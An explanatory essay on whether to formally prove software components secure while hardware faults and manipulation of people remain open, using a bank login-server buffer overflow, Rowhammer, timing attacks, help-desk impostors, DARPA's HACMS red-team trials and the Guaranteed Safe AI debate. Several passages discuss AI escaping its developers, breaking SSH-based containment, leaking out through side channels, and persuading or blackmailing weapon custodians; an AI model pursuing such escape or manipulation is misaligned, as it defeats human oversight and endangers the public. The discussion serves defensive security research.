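# Whether to prove software components secure first while manipulation and other human weaknesses remain

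## What a proof about software covers and what it leaves open

Formal verification means mathematically proving that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must or must not do. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer; Alan Turing published a proof about a program in 1949. Experts can write such proofs by hand, but the work takes years, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, and almost all the software in daily use has none. AI systems that write proofs are now reducing that work. But a bank also depends on chips, which obey physics, and on staff, whom a stranger can deceive, and proof has had much less success with either. The people who defend such systems therefore have to choose whether to prove the parts they can first, while the rest remain vulnerable.

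### The login server

Take a bank's login server, the program that receives a customer's name and password and opens the account if the two match. One of its first jobs is to copy the name into a space of eight bytes, enough for eight letters. In the programming language C the code might look like this:

```c
#define SIZE 8

struct session {
    char name[SIZE];   /* the space for the user's name */
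    char logged_in;    /* 0 means no, anything else means yes */
};

void store_name(struct session *s, const char *typed, int length) {
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        s->name[i] = typed[i];
}
```

The server sets `logged_in` to 0 when a connection opens and to 1 when the customer gives the right password. Every later part of the program checks that byte before it shows a balance or moves money. The loop copies one letter at a time until it reaches the end of what the customer typed, so "Benjamin" fills the eight places exactly. If a thief types "Benjaminx", nothing in C stops the copying after the eighth place, and the x lands in the next byte of memory, which is `logged_in`. Because x is not 0, the server now has an open session in Benjamin's name without anyone having typed a password.

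This is a memory-safety bug, an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. The fix adds one condition, so the loop continues only while `i < length` and `i < SIZE`. One possible specification for the repaired code is that `store_name` never writes outside the eight bytes of `name`.

To check that this holds, the bank could have a tester run the code on many names, but not on every possible input. There are about 18 billion billion possible inputs of eight bytes alone. Testing them all at a billion a second would take some 585 years, and inputs of nine bytes would take 256 times as long. A sensible tester would try a long name and catch this particular bug in a minute, but other bugs are harder to find. In a 2026 project of the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem, the model Claude found an error in an image decoder that appeared only with an input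 of about 64 megabytes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software").

A proof instead starts from the counter `i`, which is 0 before the first round of the loop and so lies between 0 and 8. If `i` is in that range before any given round, either the loop stops there or `i` is at most 7. In the second case, the write falls inside `name`, and adding 1 leaves `i` at no more than 8 for the next round. By induction, the same is true of every round. The argument doesn't depend on which letters the customer typed, or how many, so it covers every input, including those no tester would think of. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a similar example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group proved that a piece of code extracted from a trained black-box system adds any numbers, not only those in the training data.

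Nobody has to take such an argument on trust, because a proof checker, a small program such as the core of Lean or Rocq, can test mechanically whether each step is valid. A person or an AI system writes the argument in a form the checker can read. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker would have rejected any attempted proof of the original, faulty loop.

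That faulty loop had a specification-implementation gap, a difference between what the specification requires and what the code does. A valid proof closes this gap, but only for the property in the specification. The repaired loop keeps every write inside the eight bytes, so the theorem is true. But the loop also cuts long names short, so the server stores both Christina and Christine as "Christin" and can no longer tell their accounts apart. To rule out this mix-up, the bank would need a fuller specification that requires the server to store each name exactly or reject it. It would also need a proof of functional correctness, the property that a program does what its specification requires and doesn't merely avoid crashing.

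Someone has to think of that rule and write it down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) explains that rules of this kind often stay implicit in the code and depend on what the program is for. A written rule can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified part of a cryptographic library from the firm Cryspen. One was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. The other two were in the mathematical specification, so even a flawless proof would not have helped.

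The confused accounts and the faulty specification are both examples of the world-specification gap, which is any difference between what the specification requires and what people need from the system. Proving that the code meets its specification does not close this gap.

### Three robberies that leave the proof true

Even if the bank stores names properly and has a checked proof that `store_name` never writes outside its space, a thief still has several ways to break in.

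One way around the proof is to attack the memory chip, which holds each bit as a small electric charge. If the thief can run a program on the same machine, he can make it read certain rows of memory over and over until the disturbance flips a bit in a neighbouring row (the best-known technique is Rowhammer). If the flipped bit belongs to `logged_in`, the 0 becomes some other number and the account opens. The server's code wrote nothing outside the eight bytes, but the theorem assumes that memory keeps whatever the program puts there, and the bank's memory briefly failed to do so. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives a real example of a guarantee that excluded hardware faults. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software for the landing of the Mars rover Perseverance, but their guarantee did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor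 in the computer that ran it.

Whether this counts against the proof depends on the threat model, which lists what the designers assume an attacker can do. If it lists only messages over the network, the proof covers every stray write that `store_name` could make. If it also lists tampering with the chip, the bank needs a model of the chip as well. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes the same distinction in a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He writes that proofs about the software are enough against an adversary who can attack only through the designed digital channels, but that physical attacks require models of the device and a proof against a stronger class of adversary.

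The thief can also time the server's replies. If the server checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. The thief tries all 26 letters in the first position, repeats each guess often enough to average out network noise, keeps the slowest and moves on to the second letter. For a password of eight lowercase letters, he needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses, while blind guessing could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

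A side channel is an unintended route by which information leaks, such as timing or power use. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* treats side channels as a separate class of bug in cryptographic libraries, alongside memory-safety and functional-correctness bugs. The bank's proof covers where the program writes, not how long it runs. A stricter specification could require the comparison to take the same number of steps for every guess, and a proof could then establish that it does. That proof would still not cover how much electricity the chip draws during those steps.

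The thief can also phone the bank's help desk, give his name as Benjamin, say that he is abroad and locked out, and ask for a new password. TechRadar's *Identity is the new battleground* describes impostors who call company help desks posing as executives or staff, using personal details from LinkedIn and earlier data breaches to sound convincing. They ask the support team to reset the second login check or enrol a new device. Attackers also pose as the help desk and call employees. Mondaq's *Hackers Are Calling* describes one such campaign, which did not start from a software flaw. In the summer of 2026, attackers phoned employees of large American financial firms and steered them to counterfeit login pages that captured their passwords and one-time codes.

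Banks also get such calls about their customers' money. The insurer Coalition found that one in five transfer frauds in its 2025 claims began with false instructions sent directly to the financial institution, with an average loss of $218,000 (Hurley, 2026, *Coalition report reveals fund transfer fraudsters going straight to the bank*). Some callers could give the customer's mother's maiden name.

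Of the three robberies, the phone call is the most difficult case for proof, because a better proof about the server would not have stopped it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call it quite easy to write a formal specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They are right, and the login server could satisfy that specification perfectly. But once the help desk has reset the password, the thief has valid credentials. The bank wanted only Benjamin to get in, but the program has no variable that represents him.

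Manipulation here means getting a person to act against their own or their organisation's interest by deceiving them or exploiting their psychology. Security practitioners call it social engineering. It is the main example in this debate of a socio-technical risk, which arises from the interaction of people, organisations and technology rather than from the code alone. For example, a bank clerk who is tricked into resetting a password may be following the bank's procedure exactly.

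The proof is still useful because it shortens the list of things the bank has to trust. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical environment as examples of what stays on that list, and the help desk belongs there too.

### A dispute about priority

Almost nobody in the debate denies that proofs have some use or that manipulation matters. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) begins a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated* by saying that he quite likes formal verification. Dickson thinks it is worth continuing to verify code because AI systems may soon run power plants and water treatment works. On the other side, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) already listed deception and manipulation among the abilities of AI systems.

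Money and expert time are limited, and an hour spent proving a piece of code can't be spent training the help desk. The question is whether the next hour should go to components for which someone can write a good specification, before anyone knows how to stop attacks that come through physics or people. Many such components exist. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (a microkernel is the small innermost part of some operating systems), and adds that almost none of those in use has been verified. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that philanthropists should pay to train more people in verification.

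Hurley's *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker* reports that the security firm Mandiant attributed 32% of intrusions in 2025 to exploits of software flaws, 11% to voice phishing (deception by telephone) and 6% to email phishing. These figures do not settle whether to prove software secure first. The 32% covers every kind of flaw, including many that no specification now in use would exclude, and the percentages count intrusions, not losses.

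Some people would prove software components secure now and treat the result as one layer of defence in depth, also called the Swiss cheese approach, in which several imperfect layers cover one another's holes. Others, more ambitious, want to extend proof to hardware and institutions until little remains open. Sceptics would give proof no priority and start with whichever threats look worst. Much of their disagreement is about facts. They differ on whether closing one route lowers the total damage or just moves thieves to another, and on how often attackers get in beneath proved software. They also differ on whether a rule that a machine can check could replace a help-desk clerk's judgement, and on what a proof costs compared with the other things the same money would buy.

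### The argument from 2023 to 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro began the current debate in 2023 by claiming that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Their plan went well beyond proved software to include hardware that would run only code carrying its own proof, and DNA-synthesis machines and drones that would not operate without a proof of safety.

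In May 2024 both men and fifteen other researchers proposed a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It would equip AI systems with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They argued that testing alone would not be enough. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers described AI safety as both a technical and a societal problem, and said that they would deal mainly with the technical side.

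In August of the same year, Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to use. Hatfield-Dodds, also writing that year, argued that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly which threats are worrying and why.

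Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in 2025 that a world model need not be exact as long as it errs on the safe side, and that no amount of testing can cover every input and environment. She conceded that the approach is no panacea, should be used alongside others, and is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Later that year, Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, made an even more modest case. He argued that a proof closes the gap between specification and implementation, but attackers can still exploit side channels and the gap between the specification and the world, so a system with proved parts still has holes as a whole.

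In 2026 AI began to find software flaws and prove properties of software at scale. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May, Anthropic and its partners had used a new model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. In October Anthropic and Theorem announced machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries. RBC-Ukraine reported that each proof holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it.

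## The case for proving components now, as one layer of defence

People who want to start proving components secure now accept that an attacker can still target the memory chip or trick the help desk. They argue that software flaws do enough damage on their own to be worth removing, and that AI is making it practical to remove them.

Ammann makes this case in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replying to Dickson's objection that proof works for software but fails for physical systems. Whoever is right about physical systems, she points out "how big a deal it would be" to secure all critical computer systems, even if nothing else were secured. Her examples include the software behind power grids, water supplies and transport.

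### An end to patching

The usual alternative to proof is to find and fix bugs, increasingly with AI. Ammann thinks this is a poor strategy, because a tool that finds bugs is just as useful to an attacker. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and a tool finds each with 90% probability. The defender runs it and fixes about 90. An attacker needs only one flaw, and if his tool is equally good and its misses are unrelated to the defender's, he will find about nine of the remaining ten.

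Ammann's comparison is a little too simple, because the defender does better if both sides have the same tool and it always overlooks the same ten flaws. Defenders can also run the tool before they release the code, but they have to run it again whenever the code changes and switch to a better tool whenever somebody builds one. A proof that the program never writes outside its memory removes every flaw of that kind, including any that both sides' tools would have missed. This is why Ammann thinks verified software could plausibly let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

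*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the software firm Galois, restates the argument with newer figures. It reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in one month after searching the code with AI models, including Claude Mythos. That was more than it had fixed in the previous 15 months combined. Galois takes this as a warning of what attackers will find with the same models. It could equally be good news, since Firefox now has 423 fewer flaws, though the figure doesn't show how many remain. Galois also sells verification work, and it goes too far in calling a proof the last patch anyone needs, because the errors in Cryspen's specification would have needed a patch however good the proof was.

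Ammann now directs public money towards this work. She runs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a research agency funded by the British government. The programme began in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper that checks its outputs before they take effect. In May 2026 she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to making society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

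Dougherty wants much the same work but promises less for it. In late 2025 he renamed his newsletter about progress in Guaranteed Safe AI. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) gives as one reason that the word "guarantee" does not make people think of the Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect layers of defence cover each other's gaps. He also saw more to gain from work that is fairly easy and uncontroversial but that nobody does by default.

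He would start with pure functions, which are pieces of code whose only effect is to turn an input into an output. A function that sorts a list is an example, and its specification fits on a line or two. He does not propose to prove that an AI system is itself correct. He regards a 2024 attempt to prove facts about small neural networks as close to a negative result, because the work required rose almost with the cube of the network's width even on a toy problem. He also does not think anyone can write a specification of human values that would survive a determined attempt to exploit it.

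A proof of such a component leaves an attacker only side channels and the gap between the specification and the world, which is how Dougherty thinks proof confines attackers. It also helps defenders decide where to look: a bank with a fully proved login server could stop searching each new version for stray memory writes and spend that time examining its chips and its help desk.

### How a proof can exclude attacks that nobody listed

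If a security specification had to list the attacks it excludes, any attack missing from the list would get through. This would be a serious problem with code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run code he has supplied. He may overflow a buffer, as the thief did with the customer's name, or type database commands into a form that passes them on to the database. In return-oriented programming, he strings together fragments of the program's own code in an order its programmers never intended, so he doesn't need to write any new instructions. Attackers keep inventing such techniques, and a list can include only those already known.

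Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT whose verified cryptographic code is now in all major web browsers, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that the defender doesn't need the list. His argument treats the specification as a set *S* of permitted behaviours and writes *P(x)* for what the program *P* does on input *x*. A proof that *P* meets its specification shows that *P(x)* is in *S* for every *x*. The argument also assumes that a program on the same machine could produce at least one behaviour outside *S*, here called BAD.

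Now suppose that an attacker has found a way to inject code that makes *P* run any program he likes. He picks a program that produces BAD and sends it inside some input *a*. Then *P(a)* is BAD, which is not in *S*. But the proof covers every input, so *P(a)* is in *S*. This is a contradiction, so if the proof is valid, the attacker cannot have found a way to inject code. This holds whether he would have used a buffer, a database command or a technique that nobody has invented yet.

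Chlipala gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. A full specification would fix the answer to every request, so 2 and 3 would have to give 5. A much weaker one would require only that every answer be positive, so it would also allow 900. An attacker who could run his own code on the service could make it answer zero, which violates both specifications. A proof that the service meets either one therefore rules out such an attack, even though neither mentions buffers or injected code.

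The weak specification also exposes a limit of the argument. Suppose the service consists of a large, unproved program that works out the answers and a small, proved one that replaces anything below 1 with 1 before the answer goes out. The proof that every answer is positive is valid, but an attacker could still take over the large program completely. He couldn't make the service answer zero, but he could make it answer 900 or send him a customer's password encoded as a number. So the proof rules out an attacker who can make the service do anything at all, but not one whose code has to stay within the specification. With the full specification, he could send out only correct sums, which would do him little good.

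The proof also doesn't cover behaviour that the model leaves out, such as how long the service takes to answer. Chlipala concedes that secrets can leak this way, and attributes such leaks to oversights in the specification.

He also considers an online shopping agent with a bug that makes it keep repeating the last order. A specification that allows the agent to place only orders the user has explicitly approved would exclude the bug. But if a counterfeit shop persuades the user to approve an order for goods that don't exist, the agent still meets the specification when it places the order. No one has injected any code, so the argument yields no contradiction. The same is true when the bank's help desk gives Benjamin's new password to a thief.

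### Professional attackers against a partly proved helicopter

Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Some contractors rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a Red Team of other contractors tried to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the threat model. The attackers had no physical access to the vehicles but knew everything about the system, including its design and all the source code. The designers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can carry them out on many vehicles at once.

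The two aircraft in the programme were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The Red Team first attacked the original software. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers got into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in components from other suppliers.

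Cofer and colleagues then rebuilt the software. They divided the work between two computers, a flight computer that kept the aircraft stable and a mission computer that talked to the ground and ran the camera. They did not prove all of it, and the strength of the assurance varied a good deal from part to part:

| Part of the software | What the team could show |
|---|---|
| seL4, the microkernel on the mission computer | Proof of functional correctness, and proof that it keeps separate partitions apart |
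| Control and communication code in the new language Ivory | No memory-safety bugs, because the language excludes them |
| The helicopter's geofence, which stops it leaving a set area | Proof of functional correctness |
| The camera software and the Linux system under it | Nothing, but seL4 confined both to one partition |
| VxWorks, the operating system on the helicopter's flight computer | Nothing, but the mission computer stood between it and the outside world |
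| The tool that assembled the finished software | Proof for the communication code it generated for seL4, but not for most of the tool |

The team also proved that the quadcopter as a whole would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) states that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines with formal methods. Much of the new code was guaranteed to be memory-safe, but not to be functionally correct.

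After the first phase of rebuilding, the Red Team had six weeks with the new quadcopter and all its source code, and failed to break in. In the second phase it also failed to get into either aircraft remotely. The programme then gave the attackers administrator rights on the camera's partition, which let them run any code there, as a successful injection attack would have. They wrecked the camera software, but in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. According to DARPA, the attackers tried again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board, and failed. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later failed to break into the quadcopter too.

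The Red Team's final report is more cautious than some later accounts. *The Fracture Project* (2017), by Draper Laboratory, the contractor that led the team, found an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but also vulnerabilities that remained at the end. DARPA writes that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing else, "implies someone cannot hack it", and Ammann cites HACMS as having shown that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs.

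Some of these came from the specifications. One of the aircraft could violate its geofence, and attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the designers had modelled its braking badly. Others were in the radio communications, many aspects of which the programme had excluded from its scope early on. Draper Laboratory also warned that engineers who were not experts in the tools could overestimate the guarantees they had. Cofer and colleagues report that the Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components themselves. The attackers found flaws only where the proofs did not apply, which is close to what Dougherty's account would predict.

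The proofs' contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The original quadcopter accepted commands over an unencrypted link, and any competent engineer could have added encryption and credentials without proofs. The programme never tested the same redesign without the proofs. The Red Team also passed its findings to the builders after each phase, so the final software benefited from several rounds of ordinary bug-fixing. The test inside the camera's partition is better evidence for proof, because the attackers already had a foothold there and were contained mainly by the proved separation in seL4. Even so, an unproved kernel might also have survived six weeks.

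HACMS shows that a team can get a large part of the benefit without proving everything. Fisher and colleagues conclude that teams should verify the parts of the code that can protect the rest, rather than all of it. They compare this to retrofitting an old building against earthquakes, where engineers raise the structure, rebuild the foundations and reattach the original parts. This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to give proof priority, because otherwise they would have to wait until someone could prove the whole system.

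### Why holders of this view would not wait for the human problem

*Safeguarded AI*, the HACMS papers and Dougherty's writings all leave some human or physical weakness open. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, takes the same position. It ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, and says that verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components. On this view, a weakness at the bank's help desk is no reason to leave a hole in its server. Thieves can use that hole today, and nobody knows whether or when anyone will find a reliable defence against a persuasive caller.

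This reasoning assumes that not all thieves who fail to break into the server will turn to phone scams instead. If they all did, the bank would have paid for the proof and still lost just as much money. Field data on memory-safe code provide some evidence on whether thieves switch, but HACMS provides none, because its attackers were not allowed to deceive anyone.

However, HACMS suggests that proof can limit the damage after certain kinds of deception. In one flight test of the helicopter, an infected maintenance device in the USB socket tried to spread a virus from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. In another, malicious code in the camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The rebuilt software stopped both attacks. Fisher and colleagues describe the first kind of attacker as a disloyal maintenance worker, but the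 protection did not depend on the worker's judgement, so a loyal worker tricked into plugging in the device would have caused no more harm.

The operator at the ground station has more authority than the mechanic. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it, because the designers of a military aircraft cannot decide in advance what its operators may need to do. They add that there is no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over such a user's identity. So how far proof can limit the harm a deceived person does depends on how much authority that person has. It can hold a mechanic to the few things a mechanic needs to do, but it cannot stop an operator who may give any command from being tricked into giving a harmful one. The bank's clerk is close to the operator in this respect, because a clerk who can reset any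 customer's password can let a thief into any account.

Ammann's programme at ARIA includes some work on people as well as on mathematics and software tools. This strand, called socio-technical integration, covers how the people a system affects should agree on acceptable risks, and how a regulator can trust a proof that somebody else has produced. These are sensible questions about the legitimacy of specifications and the institutions that use them, but answering them would not help a clerk recognise an impostor.

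One can support proving software components secure without believing in world models or guarantees about physical systems. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, dismissed most of Ammann's plan as undeveloped or close to vaporware, but thought that AI could help in real ways with the poor state of software security.

Supporters of this position also expect hardened software to slow down an AI that attacks people or escapes from its developers. *AI Security Priorities* points out that AI agents may exploit weaknesses in the computers they run on and act in ways that humans cannot fully monitor. People already use AI to attack infrastructure. Galois mentions that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempt to break into the water system of the Monterrey area in Mexico, which serves more than five million people. An AI trying to spread or seize resources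 would need to get into many such systems, and each one without an exploitable flaw would delay it or force it to find another way.

Dougherty thinks this could justify protecting a power grid more than the threat from ordinary criminals would. He recalls that a researcher in AI control told him their plan for survival relied heavily on SSH and asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. If an AI could break SSH, the restrictions that people had placed on that AI from another machine might be of very little use.

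He also supports a stricter arrangement, in which an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by the AI's human overseers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* has a similar aim. Ammann wants to contain systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they can model and exploit human psychology. Her plan would deal with manipulation partly by putting a checker between the AI and the people it might manipulate.

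Neither Ammann nor Dougherty expects this defence to hold against an AI of unlimited ability. Ammann restricts her proposal to systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Dougherty thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably still escape a box proved secure through a side channel. He bets that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs some time before it becomes that dangerous, and that people will use that time to harden the software they depend on.

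## The case for extending proof to hardware, machines and institutions

Omohundro accepts that engineers will combine proved components in unproved ways for some time, which is roughly what Dougherty wants. But he considers verified software only the first stage, because he regards every part without a proof as a potential vulnerability. He expects capable AI systems to search chips, machines and the rules of institutions for weaknesses, just as they now search software.

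Tegmark and Omohundro support this view with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms. They argue that because a computer has only finitely many states, somebody could violate any safety property that has no proof, and a powerful enough AI may find out how.

The argument is less useful in practice than it sounds. A proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to produce. Checking every eight-byte name on the bank's login server would count as a proof, but would take 585 years. The theorem also applies only to the machine that the axioms describe. If they describe memory that never changes by itself, the theorem doesn't rule out a thief flipping a bit in the real chip. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that the description must go down to physics. They think this would be worth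 a great deal of money, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, compared with a world output of about $105 trillion a year.

### A proof before every action

Their plan depends on a proof checker that prevents a program from running if it rejects the program's proof. In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a person writing a specification and an AI writing a program, together with a proof that the program meets it. The program and proof may be too long for any human to follow, but the checker needs only about 350 lines of Python, so people can understand the checker and the specification and ignore the rest.

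Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into the chips in data centres. They compare the arrangement to drug regulation, in which a company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, except that the chips would enforce the requirement.

They don't expect the programs that pass this check to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would discover how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite the method as ordinary code. One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought this requirement would make such systems hopelessly uncompetitive if it applied to every potentially dangerous use. Omohundro holds that an AI that can't supply a proof shouldn't act in a dangerous setting. Even if he is right, a company that skipped the proof would still have the better product, so the plan needs nearly all powerful chips to enforce the rule.

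A small version of the gatekeeper already exists. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model has to prove that certain conditions hold before its code may call a dangerous function. In a case study on file systems, the model needed one attempt to write code that provably avoided a form of path traversal, in which an attacker types a file name that leads out of the permitted folder. The tool works out the conditions itself, so the user doesn't have to write formal logic, but it can do so only because "stay inside this folder" is easy to state.

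The software stage has gone fairly well since then. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI could write code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Within a year Anthropic and Theorem had proofs about 123 libraries. Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote in a 2024 post, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, that many researchers expected AI to reach PhD level at proving theorems in about two years, and that forecast held up. The post's hopeful scenario for 2025, in which software vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared and chipmakers produced provably secure chips for every purpose, has not happened.

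### Hardware that notices tampering

A thief who can open a device's case may be able to bypass the proof checker by wiring around it. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore put sensors in the device for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation and electric and magnetic fields. If these detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys, a step known as zeroisation. The thief could then no longer read the secrets that the keys protected or pass the device off as genuine. Apple and Intel already sell chips with protected areas for keys. Tegmark and Omohundro want something much stronger, a proof that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They acknowledge that an attacker who only wants to disable the device can set off the sensors on purpose.

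They use the term "provable contracts" for the rules that such hardware enforces. One contract might stop an AI from running after a certain date or outside a certain country. Another might make a chip depend on a steady supply of digital tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them. A meta-contract would govern changes to the contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

Tegmark and Omohundro would also deal with much of the danger from manipulation in this way. They expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons and other dangerous facilities, so they don't want small groups of people, or AI, to have that power. Secure hardware would permit a launch only under precisely stated conditions. People have been careless with launch controls before. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code that guarded American nuclear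 missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years.

The idea is sensible, because an attacker would gain little by deceiving an officer who can't launch a missile alone. But people would still have to write the conditions and vote on changes to them. An attacker could try to deceive the voters instead, although he would have to deceive more people and they would have more time to notice.

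### World model, safety specification and verifier

A proof about a program usually covers its output, such as a command to brake, but people care more about the effects, including whether the car hits anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues try to cover those effects with the three parts of their architecture. Before an AI's proposed action goes ahead, the verifier has to show that every outcome the world model allows meets the safety specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

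Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of their framework by how much safety it would offer. World models run from level 0, which means having no world model, to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 4 would be a model formally verified against the laws of physics, which is what Tegmark and Omohundro are aiming for. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 and above count as strong guarantees, well above ordinary red-teaming.

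Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the world model uses a sound over-approximation, which includes everything that could really happen and usually some things that could not.

Suppose a delivery robot is heading towards a pedestrian five metres away. It needs one second to stop and travels two metres in that time. The specification is that it must never touch anyone while moving. The model assumes only that she may walk in any direction at no more than two metres a second. In the worst case, she walks straight at the robot and covers two metres while it brakes. The gap is then 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 metre, so the robot can safely wait until now to brake, whatever she does within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way, with a model that gives a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that has to check all of them.

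If she runs at four metres a second, the calculation gives 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, and the robot may hit her. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about her speed was wrong. The designer could assume ten metres a second, which is faster than almost anyone can run. But the robot would then have to brake whenever anyone was within 12 metres, so it would never move on a busy pavement.

Bounds can also become uselessly wide for purely mathematical reasons. In the discussion under his post with Goldhaber, Omohundro gives the example of *x* − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two *x*s as unrelated will find only that it lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of *x* in half and applying the method to each piece narrows the bounds to −0.5 and 0.5, and using ten equal pieces narrows them to −0.1 and 0.1.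 But a large language model has billions of such quantities, and another commenter objected that the bounds would widen until they ruled out nothing. Omohundro granted that bounding a large network might not be fruitful, which is why he would rather have the network write a simple program and prove things about the program.

The model used in a proof may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps should be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, that minimum is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million and about 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand.

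This calculation is much less reassuring against an intelligent attacker. If the model fails in one situation out of a million, he will try to bring about that situation. Omohundro accepts this, and points out that engineers' good models of how steel beams bend are no use if somebody has tampered with the steel at the factory. He would extend the model to cover the tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues would also watch for signs that the world model is wrong while the AI is running, and hand control to a simpler backup if any appear. For a car on a motorway, the backup has to be able to drive to a safe place, since switching off the controller could itself kill someone.

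Proponents reply to sceptics that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others see and criticise those beliefs. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can do so well enough for a proof to be worth having.

### Votes, contracts and markets

Goldhaber and Omohundro also want to extend proof to money, contracts, voting and government. Omohundro's examples include prediction markets and quadratic voting, a system in which casting *n* votes on an issue costs *n*² credits. Three votes cost 9 credits and six cost 36, so people can express strong preferences, but each extra vote costs more than the last.

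A proof could establish that the voting software always charges the right price and never loses a vote. This would be useful, since hackers were still finding vulnerabilities in American voting machines in 2024, as Omohundro points out. But a voter with two accounts could cast three votes from each, paying 9 + 9 = 18 credits for six votes instead of 36, and the software would still meet its specification. To stop her, the election authority has to know which accounts belong to the same person, so it must go back to checking documents and faces.

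Omohundro also hopes provable contracts could solve problems in which everyone would gain from restraint but nobody wants to go first. For example, two AI companies might each be willing to limit the size of their models if the other did the same. Hardware in both data centres could enforce the agreement, so neither would have to trust the other's word. Dalrymple and colleagues see a similar use in treaties between countries, and note that several nuclear treaties became possible partly because each side could check what the other was doing.

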